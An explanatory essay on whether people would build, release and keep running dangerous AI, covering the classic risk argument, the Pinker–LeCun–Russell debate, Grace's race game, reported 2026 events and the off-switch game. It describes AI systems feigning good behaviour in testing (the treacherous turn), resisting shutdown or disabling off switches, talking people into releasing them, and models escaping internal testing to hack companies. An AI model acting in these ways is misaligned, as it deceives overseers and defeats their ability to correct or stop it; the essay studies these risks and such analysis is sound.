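# Would people really build and deploy dangerous AI? The objections of 2017 to 2022 and how the risk argument answered them

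## What did the classic argument say about who would build and release the system?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. The best-known case for worrying about this risk is the classic argument. It came mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute in California, who developed it during the 2000s, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set it out at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument holds that very capable AI systems would be hard to align with human purposes and dangerous if misaligned, meaning that they competently pursued goals their makers did not intend.

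Between 2017 and 2022 a number of critics, some of whom worked on AI safety, asked why anyone would build a dangerous AI system, release it and leave it on. A technology that is hard to make safe harms nobody unless people do all three, and it isn't obvious why they would. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written more about the people who would make these decisions than short summaries of their views suggest, though mostly outside the classic argument itself.

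### The argument in steps

Neither author put the argument in exactly the form below, though Yudkowsky came close. When the economist Bryan Caplan doubted him, Yudkowsky asked which of a series of numbered statements Caplan would deny. Caplan (2016) quoted the list in his reply, and it opens with claims about what an AI system might want and what it would do to get it. Most versions come down to five steps:

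1. People can build AI systems far more capable than any human being.
2. A system like that could have almost any goal.
3. Almost any goal would give it reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.
4. Goals that are good for people are hard to specify and hard to instil.
5. So the default result of building such a system is catastrophe.

The first step rests on physics more than on any forecast. In his TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) noted that a biological neuron fires roughly 200 times a second while a transistor runs through billions of cycles, and that a brain has to fit inside a skull while a computer can fill a warehouse. The comparison doesn't show when machines will reach the human level, but it makes that level seem an unlikely place for progress to stop.

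The second step is the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any goal can go together with a high level of intelligence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, explain that Bostrom understands intelligence as skill at finding the best means to an end. More of this skill makes a system better at pursuing any goal but doesn't improve the goal itself. The philosophers Müller and Cannon object that a system would need a richer intelligence to threaten humanity, one that includes reflection on its own goals, and that a system able to reflect might not keep an arbitrary goal for long. Bales and colleagues reply that people have threatened large parts of humanity without such reflection. That reply seems good enough for the classic argument, which at this step needs only the possibility of a capable system with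 a bad goal. The thesis doesn't establish how likely such a system is, which depends on the goals that engineers, training methods and data will actually produce.

*Instrumental convergence*, the third step, is the claim that most goals give a capable agent reason to gain power and avoid being shut down. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to pay for research assistants and for computers to search through possible proofs. Muehlhauser and Bostrom conclude in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a machine with almost any final goal would want to take the resources that people depend on. A system whose goal is to do nothing would be an exception, since it would have little use for money.

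Bostrom's standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, a machine whose one goal is to make paperclips. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) credited the example to him. The goal is harmless in a factory, but a system far more capable than people could always make more paperclips if it had more metal and energy. It would make fewer if somebody switched it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Such a system could be dangerous to people without hating them, because they are in its way and their atoms could be used to make paperclips.

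The fourth step claims that the obvious remedy, giving the machine a better goal, is harder than it sounds. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter in an Oxford volume published in 2008, divides the difficulty into technical failure, where a system does not work the way its builders think it does, and philosophical failure, where they build the wrong thing and success helps nobody. Yudkowsky's example of technical failure was a proposal to train machines to recognise happy human faces and voices, and then to make happiness, as the trained machine recognises it, their basic motive. A weak system built this way would please people, but a very powerful one might satisfy the same learned test by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. Small, harmless versions of the problem do occur. Bales and colleagues describe a system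 whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points, so it learned to steer in circles collecting them.

### From "hard to make safe" to "in use"

People appear only in the first step of the classic argument, as builders. By the fourth step, the claim is that a safe system is hard to make. But the conclusion requires unsafe systems that someone has put to use, or that need no one's permission to act, and the difficulty of making a safe system doesn't by itself establish either. Similarly, the fact that most candidate drugs fail in testing is a good reason to expect few new drugs, but not to expect pharmacies to sell many harmful ones.

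A calculation with invented numbers makes the gap easier to see. Suppose developers produce 1,000 capable systems and 900 of them are misaligned. Suppose they recognise 99 of every 100 misaligned systems, shelve those, and release everything else. Nine misaligned systems get out alongside 100 sound ones. Alignment here is very hard, with a failure rate of 90 per cent, yet only about 8 per cent of released systems are misaligned. If developers catch just half of the bad ones, 450 get out and the figure is 82 per cent. The technical problem is equally hard in both cases, and the whole difference comes from how well people screen. (Whether the world could survive even nine is a separate matter, on which Yudkowsky had a firm opinion.)

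The screening involves three human choices. To *build* a system is to design it and get it working, perhaps only in a laboratory. To *release* it, which AI researchers usually call deployment, is to move it out of development and testing into a position of real-world influence. To *leave it running* is to keep it in that position while evidence about its behaviour comes in. A research team decides to build the system before anyone has seen how it behaves. Executives or officials decide whether to release it after seeing test results. Operators, customers and regulators decide whether to leave it running once they have a record of its behaviour in use.

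Good judgement at any of these points could prevent the disaster, so anyone predicting it must either explain why judgement would fail at all of them or show that some of them don't matter. Two premises would explain the failures. The *incentive premise* is that people will have strong reasons to build and use capable, goal-pursuing AI systems. The *deployment premise* is that people will release misaligned systems, or leave them running, despite the danger.

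### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about the people involved

Summaries of the classic argument, by both supporters and critics, tend to skip both premises. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critical assessment of Yudkowsky's organisation, reconstructed its view in a few steps: someone may create an AI vastly more intelligent than people; it will probably try to maximise a utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is; people will not be able to stop it; so the function had better be in harmony with what people want. These steps go directly from the AI's creation to its being unstoppable. Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, complained that he could find no clear statement of the argument and had to construct one. In his version, if someone builds an advanced system without a provably friendly design, the next step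 will probably be a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in capability, where one might expect a product launch.

Academic readers have followed the same outline. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's map of the book's central argument, begins with the machine's power to take control of the earth's resources, then covers orthogonality and instrumental convergence. As Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* describes it, the 2025 restatement by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares still keeps this form, arguing that catastrophe is inevitable if nobody solves the alignment problem before superintelligence exists.

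Yudkowsky took up the builders' motives on his first page. Few people, he wrote, would push a button that they clearly knew would cause a global catastrophe. He was alarmed by people who felt sure that the button did something else. Researchers might assemble an intelligent system from algorithms that happened to work, without deeply understanding how the whole operated, and believe on vague grounds that it would be friendly. Or they might think it too weak to hurt anyone, and so not care enough what it did. He thought people could survive not knowing how to build a friendly AI, as long as they recognized that they didn't know. His argument therefore didn't require anyone to destroy the world on purpose, and he had already granted that hardly anyone would.

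Yudkowsky also told a story about a release, which he admitted might be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. They had kept back another 100 photographs for testing, and the network sorted all of these correctly. The researchers handed it to the Pentagon, which soon returned it because the network did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The people involved built the system in good faith, released it because it had passed an honest test and withdrew it when it failed. They could withdraw it because the failure was obvious and the network could not resist. Yudkowsky did not expect either condition to hold for a superhuman system.

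He assumed that some parties would make a tremendous effort to build AI and that one of them would eventually succeed, but he said little about why they would want it so badly. He would not have relied on controls over supercomputers to stop them, because laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues came closer to a premise about incentives when they argued that AI's benefits, and the competitive advantages it would bring, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

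*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, explains the release decision through a story. It imagines AI systems spreading gradually into cars, factories and armies, with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck hitting oncoming traffic or a military drone firing on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement. Some people call for tighter regulation and others for smarter systems. The industry keeps building smarter systems, and these do have fewer accidents. The public concludes from the accident statistics that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is.

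Then a research group makes progress on a general machine intelligence. The researchers keep it in a sandbox, an isolated software environment, and test it carefully. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. Anyone who still objects faces a long record of false alarms, large industries that governments regard as vital to the economy and military security, scientists who have built careers on the work, and most of a century of effort that is finally about to succeed. The last tests give the best possible results, and the researchers release the system.

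In the *treacherous turn*, a misaligned system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it can succeed. Bostrom summarized the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." A weak system has reason to cooperate whether its goals are good or bad, because cooperation keeps it in operation and wins it trust. Developers therefore cannot tell good goals from bad ones by testing the system in the sandbox.

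The turn can happen without advance planning. A system with the goal of making its sponsor happy might serve sincerely and well for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal better. In a stranger variant, the system accepts its own termination. It malfunctions in some reassuring way, and the engineers who examine it believe they have learned something. They then put more trust in the next system, which has similar goals, so switching off the first achieves less than it seemed to.

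Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog by the legal scholar John Danaher, called this chapter the most important in the book and predicted that critics would seize on its reasoning. A commentary on the chapter at the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists careful safety testing before release as one of two obvious criticisms, and reports that Bostrom rejects it because of the treacherous turn. His reply doesn't require a reckless company or government, because everyone in the story who approves the release sincerely thinks the system is safe, but it does require a deception that completely fools competent testers. He also presented it as a story, which makes one route to release vivid and believable but gives little reason to think events would usually go that way.

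Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* adds competition. Bostrom says a race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken by another, which can lead projects to hurry and put less into safety. He and two colleagues also developed this idea as a formal model. A developer in such a race might release a system despite having doubts about it. But the passage appears in a discussion of strategy six chapters after the argument for doom, and is not part of that argument.

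In his 2015 talk, Bostrom said that making superintelligent AI is a very hard challenge and that making it safe is a further challenge on top of that. The risk, he said, is that somebody solves the first without having solved the second. He did not describe the builder's motives or any decision to release the system. Earlier in the talk, he had explained why he thought no such decision was necessary. He argued that people should not count on keeping a superintelligence locked up, because it could find a bug in its confinement or talk someone into helping it, and that "sooner or later, it will out."

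### Why a sudden jump made release look unimportant

No one has to release a system that will get out on its own. Both authors took seriously the prospect of a *discontinuous take-off*, a jump in AI capability much faster than past trends predicted. The usual mechanism was self-improvement: a system good enough at AI research improves its own code, the improved version is better at making improvements, and the process repeats. In *What I Think If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described such cascades carrying a system close to the limits of its hardware.

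His favourite analogy was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite layer by layer. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others, and the reaction grows if each split causes, on average, more than one further split. If *k* is that average, and each improvement to an AI system similarly leads to *k* more, then one improvement yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in total, or 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. At *k* = 0.9994 the process dies out after about 1,667 improvements, while at *k* = 1.0006 the total has no limit. The physicists crossed the threshold by adding layers slowly and steadily, and AI researchers could likewise cross it in the course of ordinary work.

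After that, events might move very fast. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would do a year of human thinking every 31 seconds. Yudkowsky imagined such a mind obtaining molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, in about a week. It would then have what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one agent to dominate the world. Bostrom wrote that once a system has this advantage, any attempt to stop it will fail.

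On these assumptions, only the choice to build still matters. A system could become unstoppable overnight during development, before anyone had decided whether to release it, and people could then no longer choose whether to leave it running. Good screening also loses most of its value, because one failure is enough. In the invented example, developers shelved 891 of their 900 misaligned systems, but any one of the remaining nine could take over the world. Yudkowsky expected the first system past the threshold to determine the outcome for everyone, and he concluded that it had to be friendly.

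Yudkowsky's chapter does discuss release and withdrawal, but as part of a scenario he considered easy. He wrote that humanity would have a comfortable way through if its institutions could reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the friendly ones power that people could take back. Critics later described something close to this as the normal course of events. Yudkowsky planned for the sudden jump instead, and he gave three reasons for assuming one: it was the conservative assumption, it discouraged people from building AI without understanding it, and he thought large jumps were probable. The first two are reasons to design against a jump, but only the third is a reason to expect one, and it was open to challenge. One reader of *What I Think If Not Why* objected that a system's ability to improve itself need not lead to a cascade. The legal scholar Peter Salib, whose argument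 Bales and colleagues report, doubts that a system would want to improve itself if it could not control the goals of its improved successor.

Suppose capability rises over years, through many versions from several developers, and no system can overpower the world on the day it first works. A system then gains influence largely because people keep connecting it to their customers, bank accounts or weapons. People also learn from failures along the way. A misaligned system of middling ability may fail in public, like the network that recognised the weather, and whoever decides on the next release will have heard about it. The treacherous turn still partly explains why they might approve that release, since a good enough deception defeats slow testing as well as fast. But the deception now has to work across many systems, including early ones that may not deceive well.

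Later writers therefore treated the human choices separately. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put less weight than some earlier authors on an extremely rapid rise in capability or on one actor dominating the world, and he included the incentives to build and deploy such systems in his premises, though he denied that the basic concern had changed. Bales and colleagues likewise separate the question of why anyone would develop and deploy such systems from the question of why the systems would seek power. Yudkowsky had earlier written that if no sharp jumps came, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs friendly, and he expected most AI researchers not to want unfriendly ones. Anyone who predicts catastrophe from gradual progress has to explain why those researchers, and the people they work for, would release unfriendly AIs anyway.

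## Would anyone build a system they knew could be dangerous?

A common reply to the classic argument is that nobody would be foolish enough to build the machine it describes. In the late 2010s, the reply's best-known advocates were Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook. Both also doubted that superintelligence was near, but their objection about the builders doesn't depend on that doubt.

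### What Pinker and LeCun said

Pinker made the objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and again a year later in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, a chapter in the collection *Possible Minds*. He called the catastrophe stories self-refuting because they depend on people who are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet so idiotic that they give it control of the universe without testing how it works. They also depend on an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its makers meant. His advice on a computer that was malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamper-proof was "Don't build one."

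The complaint about the makers is harder to dismiss than the one about elementary mistakes, which does not apply because a system can know exactly what its makers meant and still pursue something else.

LeCun made this objection in October 2019, after he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published an article called "Don't Fear the Terminator". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook argument that followed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had argued that even a robot told to fetch coffee would have reason to stop people switching it off. LeCun answered that this could matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He compared Russell's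 warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but he saw no reason why anyone would leave out the brakes.

The objection combines four claims, and some are much better than others:

1. Nobody would want a system that might kill them.
2. Nobody would release such a system untested.
3. Engineers make technology safe as they develop it.
4. Society would forbid anything that stayed too dangerous.

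### How well the four claims hold up

Almost nobody would want such a system. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made the point more forcefully than Pinker did. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) notes that people never build many of the machines they could build, because those machines are worthless. Her example is a machine that sprays excrement in your eyes. A superintelligence that would probably destroy the world whenever somebody asked it to do a task would be worthless in the same way. But Grace was describing AI that would be ruinous to its creators "according to our best understanding", and she allowed that people might still make it by mistake. What people want to build depends on what they think it will do. Yudkowsky had already granted that hardly anyone would knowingly press the fatal button, so this claim does very little to weaken the classic argument.

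The claim about testing is also plausible, at least for large companies. But a system can pass a test for the wrong reason, as the tank-spotting network did, and Bostrom's treacherous turn describes a system that passes on purpose. Russell gave a more ordinary example when Francesca Rossi, another participant in the debate, asked why anyone would build machines that were not aligned with human values. He answered that people do it all the time, and pointed to social media systems that select whatever gets the most clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. Russell thought this proved his case. In his view, Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and it had already given that objective to a system connected to billions of people.

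LeCun found the story unremarkable. He argued that people correct bad side effects when they appear, as they did when early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts. The Facebook case supports Russell by refuting the idea that competent people don't release systems with bad objectives, but it also supports LeCun's expectation that they will fix them afterwards. By the end, LeCun saw the disagreement as being about whether anyone might inadvertently produce a system with a bad objective that nobody could modify and enough power to threaten humanity, which is a much better question than whether engineers are stupid. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun*, a later assessment, expressed doubt that the exchange had significantly changed anyone's mind.

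Pinker's best evidence concerns engineering culture. Rates of death from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent, and often by 99 per cent, since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics and responding with regulations, devices and design changes. Pinker expected developers to treat AI the same way, building it in increments, testing it and constantly adjusting it. When he debated Russell in 2020, in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, he added that car designers fit a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as aiming for speed.

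Pinker's record of improving safety is real, and anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain why the improvement would stop. Engineers could learn from past accidents because each one left plenty of people alive to make the next machine better. Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who moderated much of the 2019 debate, made this point to LeCun. He said that when people had only weak tools, their mistakes did limited, local damage, but as tools and organisations become more powerful, a single mistake can threaten the whole of society and leave little time to react. Pinker's record is therefore good evidence about AI systems whose failures people survive, and these may be nearly all AI systems.

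Pinker argued that norms and institutions control what people do with technology far more than the technology itself does. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned Pinker's class of graduate students not to work on speech recognition, because he could imagine no use for it except government surveillance. Rich countries have long had the technology to put a monitored camera in every bar and bedroom, but democratic governments have had neither the will nor the means to do it. In the 2020 conversation, Pinker even complained that society was too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

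Nuclear power supports Pinker's case less than he thought. Russell said that Chernobyl had shrunk the industry by a factor of ten or more, which does show that the public will turn against a valuable technology. But the public turned after the explosion, and Pinker himself blamed Chernobyl on Soviet bungling, which means that incompetent people were running a reactor even though the dangers were obvious. Russell also used climate change to answer LeCun, who had said that a threat to humanity's existence would have to be explicitly designed as one. Russell replied that nobody designed fossil-fuel companies for that purpose, yet they had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and then ran a campaign that kept society from stopping them.

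### Why sensible people might build it anyway

None of the replies so far depends on builders being malicious or stupid. As Yudkowsky had warned, they may not know that their system is dangerous.

People may also know that a system could be dangerous but disagree about how dangerous it is. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability that people could fix the alignment problem, while Russell was not willing to take such a risk with everyone's existence. Intelligent people can hold either view, but they would make different decisions about the same machine, and the decision to go ahead will tend to come from whoever is least worried.

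Bengio himself feared that one person might act stupidly or, more likely, greedily, to gain power. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the danger and holding back. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If each is 99 per cent reliable, it rises to about 90 per cent. Real developers read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes would overlap, and all ten would be more likely to hold back than in this calculation.

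A single careless developer is enough to cause a disaster only if its system can overpower everyone else's. LeCun thought other AI systems would police a rogue one. That reply would be much weaker if capability jumped suddenly, because no other system could then match the rogue one.

### A forecast and a proposal

The forecast that people won't build dangerous AI is easy to confuse with the proposal that they could choose not to. Pinker offered the forecast as a reason not to worry. Grace does worry, and she complained that people who feared extinction had spent over a decade trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence while barely considering whether to ask others not to build a bad one.

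She thought they had underrated how often societies hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Geneticists declared a moratorium on early experiments with recombinant DNA, then accepted guidelines that prohibited some of them. Countries with very different cultures barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, even though these might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement stops them. China imprisoned a scientist who used gene editing on babies.

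People sometimes neglect a valuable technology without meaning to. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, about 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses.

Grace's list refutes the idea that people inevitably build whatever is useful, but it is weaker evidence that they could hold back AI for long. A country that delays a vaccine doesn't usually fear that a rival will use the vaccine to dominate it. And the Chinese scientist edited the babies before anybody stopped him. The world can recover from one breach of a norm against gene editing, but according to the classic argument, it couldn't recover from one unaligned superintelligence.

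Grace replied to the worry about rivals with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. That is an ordinary arms race. She then supposed that building might destroy everything, costing each player ten units whoever built. The payoffs to one player are as follows:

| | Builds alone | Both build | Only the other builds | Neither builds |
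|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of doom | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50 per cent chance | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| Certain doom | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

Building is always the better choice if there is no chance of doom, and always the worse one if doom is certain. Grace called the version with certain doom the suicide race. If *p* is the probability of doom, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it beats doing nothing only when *p* is below 45 per cent. But if the other player is going to build anyway, building too is the better choice until *p* reaches 90 per cent. Between 45 and 90 per cent, the best choice is to do whatever the other player does.

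As Grace said, her numbers are made up, and ten units is a small loss for human extinction. Suppose each player loses 100 units from doom instead. Building alone then makes sense only when *p* is below about 8 per cent. The 90 per cent threshold stays the same, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger. So fear of extinction, though a strong reason not to start, is a weak reason to stay out once somebody else has started. That last result depends on the game's simplicity. In a fuller model, where one side's safety work also protects the other, Grace found a case in which a player should go as slowly as possible even though the chance of doom was only 7 per cent and the opponent was racing.

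Yudkowsky thought restraint would fail for a different reason. In *AGI Ruin*, published six months before Grace's essay, he wrote that people can't just decide not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He argued that the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed over time by ever weaker groups. In his view, if every powerful developer refrained, that would only delay the disaster. Building something weak and safe wouldn't help either, just as building a sponge, which is very safe, wouldn't stop Facebook's researchers from destroying the world six months later.

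Yudkowsky chose Facebook because its AI laboratory had leaders who, in his words, "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". LeCun had argued that there was no need to worry because people like himself had good sense. Yudkowsky thought LeCun's confidence made it more likely that somebody would go ahead and build a dangerous system.

Grace answered that delay is worthwhile. One extra year gives the world eight billion more person-years to work on the problem, and public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020. Regulation and public distaste often hold a technology back for much longer than a year or two. She also guessed that convincing the ten most important laboratory leaders might be enough for a decent slowdown. She wrote that Yudkowsky assumes a world full of groups that are either trying to destroy it or badly mistaken, and that such a world is not inevitable.

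*AGI Ruin* makes a good case that one company or country can't solve the problem by abstaining. It doesn't show that abstaining is hopeless if everyone does it, because Yudkowsky made an exception for a complete, worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares called for a similar halt. That call makes sense only if they reject Pinker's forecast and accept that Grace's proposal is at least possible.

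### What the builders say now

Since then, some of the people building AI have spoken about the danger themselves. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and warned that the companies were gambling with people's lives. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention surged, then grew further when the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

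Coxon's colleagues did not contradict him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These are not fringe opinions in the field. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

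In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Work continued, and on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

In its simplest form, Pinker and LeCun's forecast was that anybody who understood the danger would decline to build the system. People who understand the danger well, and say so in public, are building it anyway, which counts against that forecast. Their estimate of 10 per cent may be wrong, but believing in a risk of that size doesn't reliably stop people.

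However, a more careful version of the forecast may still be right, namely that nobody would knowingly release a system they expected to cause a catastrophe. Nobody has done so yet, and the evidence of 2026 leaves open whether anyone would. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and feared a later superintelligence arising from self-improvement. He and his colleagues may therefore sincerely judge that every system they have released is safe enough.

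There are also signs that the institutions Pinker trusted exist. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic called for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Center's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how models at the two companies escaped from internal testing and hacked into real companies. Both developers took steps to pause training while they investigated, as companies with a safety culture should. But the models did their damage during testing, before release, so a promise never to release an untested system would not have prevented it.

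Pinker imagined engineers handing over control of the world all at once. Anthropic's engineers instead face a series of smaller decisions, each about a model somewhat more capable than the last one they judged safe. Hubinger believes these decisions could eventually lead to superintelligence, and he wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning it.

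## Could people simply turn it off?

Probably the most common reply to the classic argument is that if developers release a dangerous system by mistake, the people running it can switch it off. This idea is older than the argument. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, quote a 1951 radio talk in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. An article in the magazine Skeptic argues that AI has advanced slowly enough for people to add safeguards along the way, and that they would have time to reprogram a system whose motives went wrong. Similarly, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, says in The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025) that putting robots to work takes much longer than anyone expects, so people would have time to stop a malevolent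 AI.

Having time helps only if the system lets people switch it off and the people in charge of it want to.

### The robot that fetches coffee

In his debate with LeCun, Russell gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which shows why a system might not let people turn it off. As he had explained in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), the robot doesn't need to be given a survival instinct. It can't fetch the coffee if it is off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. Russell complained that people who say "switch them off" talk as if superintelligent machines would be too stupid to think of being switched off.

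His argument does assume a fairly capable robot. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts it with MuZero, a game-playing system from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and has no way to prevent it, so its goals don't affect whether it stops. Goals could make a difference for a robot that knows about its switch and can reach it, or for a program that can copy itself to a new server.

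Russell's remedy was to change the robot's goal. It should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people choose. Such a robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, because when a person reaches for the switch, the robot can learn that it is probably about to do something she wouldn't like.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a group that included Russell, turned this idea into a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

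- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which yields *U*, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot tries to maximize the human's payoff. A perfectly rational human allows the action when its payoff, *U*, is positive and presses the switch when *U* is negative, so deferring always yields the larger of *U* and 0. The expected value of deferring (the average weighted by probability, written E) is therefore E[max(*U*, 0)]. A robot that doesn't defer has to choose while *U* is still uncertain, and the best it can get is max(E[*U*], 0). Deferring is never worse, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least *U* and at least 0, so its average must be at least E[*U*] and at least 0.

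For example, suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm, so the robot does better by not disabling its off switch.

The result holds even when the robot is very confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. The robot thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure she would want it. Booking straight away is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the robot still asks, but it gains only half a unit by doing so.

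### How the guarantee fails

Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human in the first example chooses wrongly with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is now worth 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 6 − 10*p*, and acting at once is still worth 2. The robot therefore defers only if *p* is below 0.4.

That leaves plenty of room for human error, but the hotel example leaves very little. Deferring there is worth 40.5 − 41*p*, while booking at once is worth 40, so the assistant stops asking once *p*, the chance of a mistake, passes about 1.2 per cent. The mistake needn't be Alice's, because, as Neth points out, a noisy connection might make the robot hear "no" when she said "yes".

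A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing by deferring to a human, and any chance of human error gives it a reason not to. Sometimes people would want it not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car is right to be sure of its goal, but a system that was equally sure of a wrong goal would be dangerous.

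*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through such a case using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider theory behind the off-switch game. In Carey's game, the system's model of human preferences has a 10 per cent chance of containing a programming error that turns a minus sign into a plus. Half of these errors are serious and make the system assign a large benefit to an action that would reduce the human's payoff by 50. When she tells it to shut down, it carries on, because nothing she could do would change its estimate that carrying on is better. This happens in 5 per cent of games, for an average loss of 2.5 per game. The most she can win in any game is 2, so she would do better not to play.

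The faulty system is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell recommended, but it treats the mistaken part of its model as certain. Carey's objection seems to me the most damaging to the off-switch game, because people most need a shutdown button when the programmers have got something else wrong.

Carey's alternative was to hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. In the same game, this makes the human's average result positive again, at 0.9. But if the system can avoid the situation where the button works, it does, and the losses return. Carey concluded that designers need a small, simple shutdown module whose code they can check rigorously, and a system that has no incentive to remove it.

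Neth adds that a robot might not value learning about human preferences. The mathematics relies on the assumption that the robot maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Designers might prefer a cautious robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but such a robot can have reason to avoid information because it might be misled. Perfect updating also requires so much computation that no real system is likely to manage it in every case.

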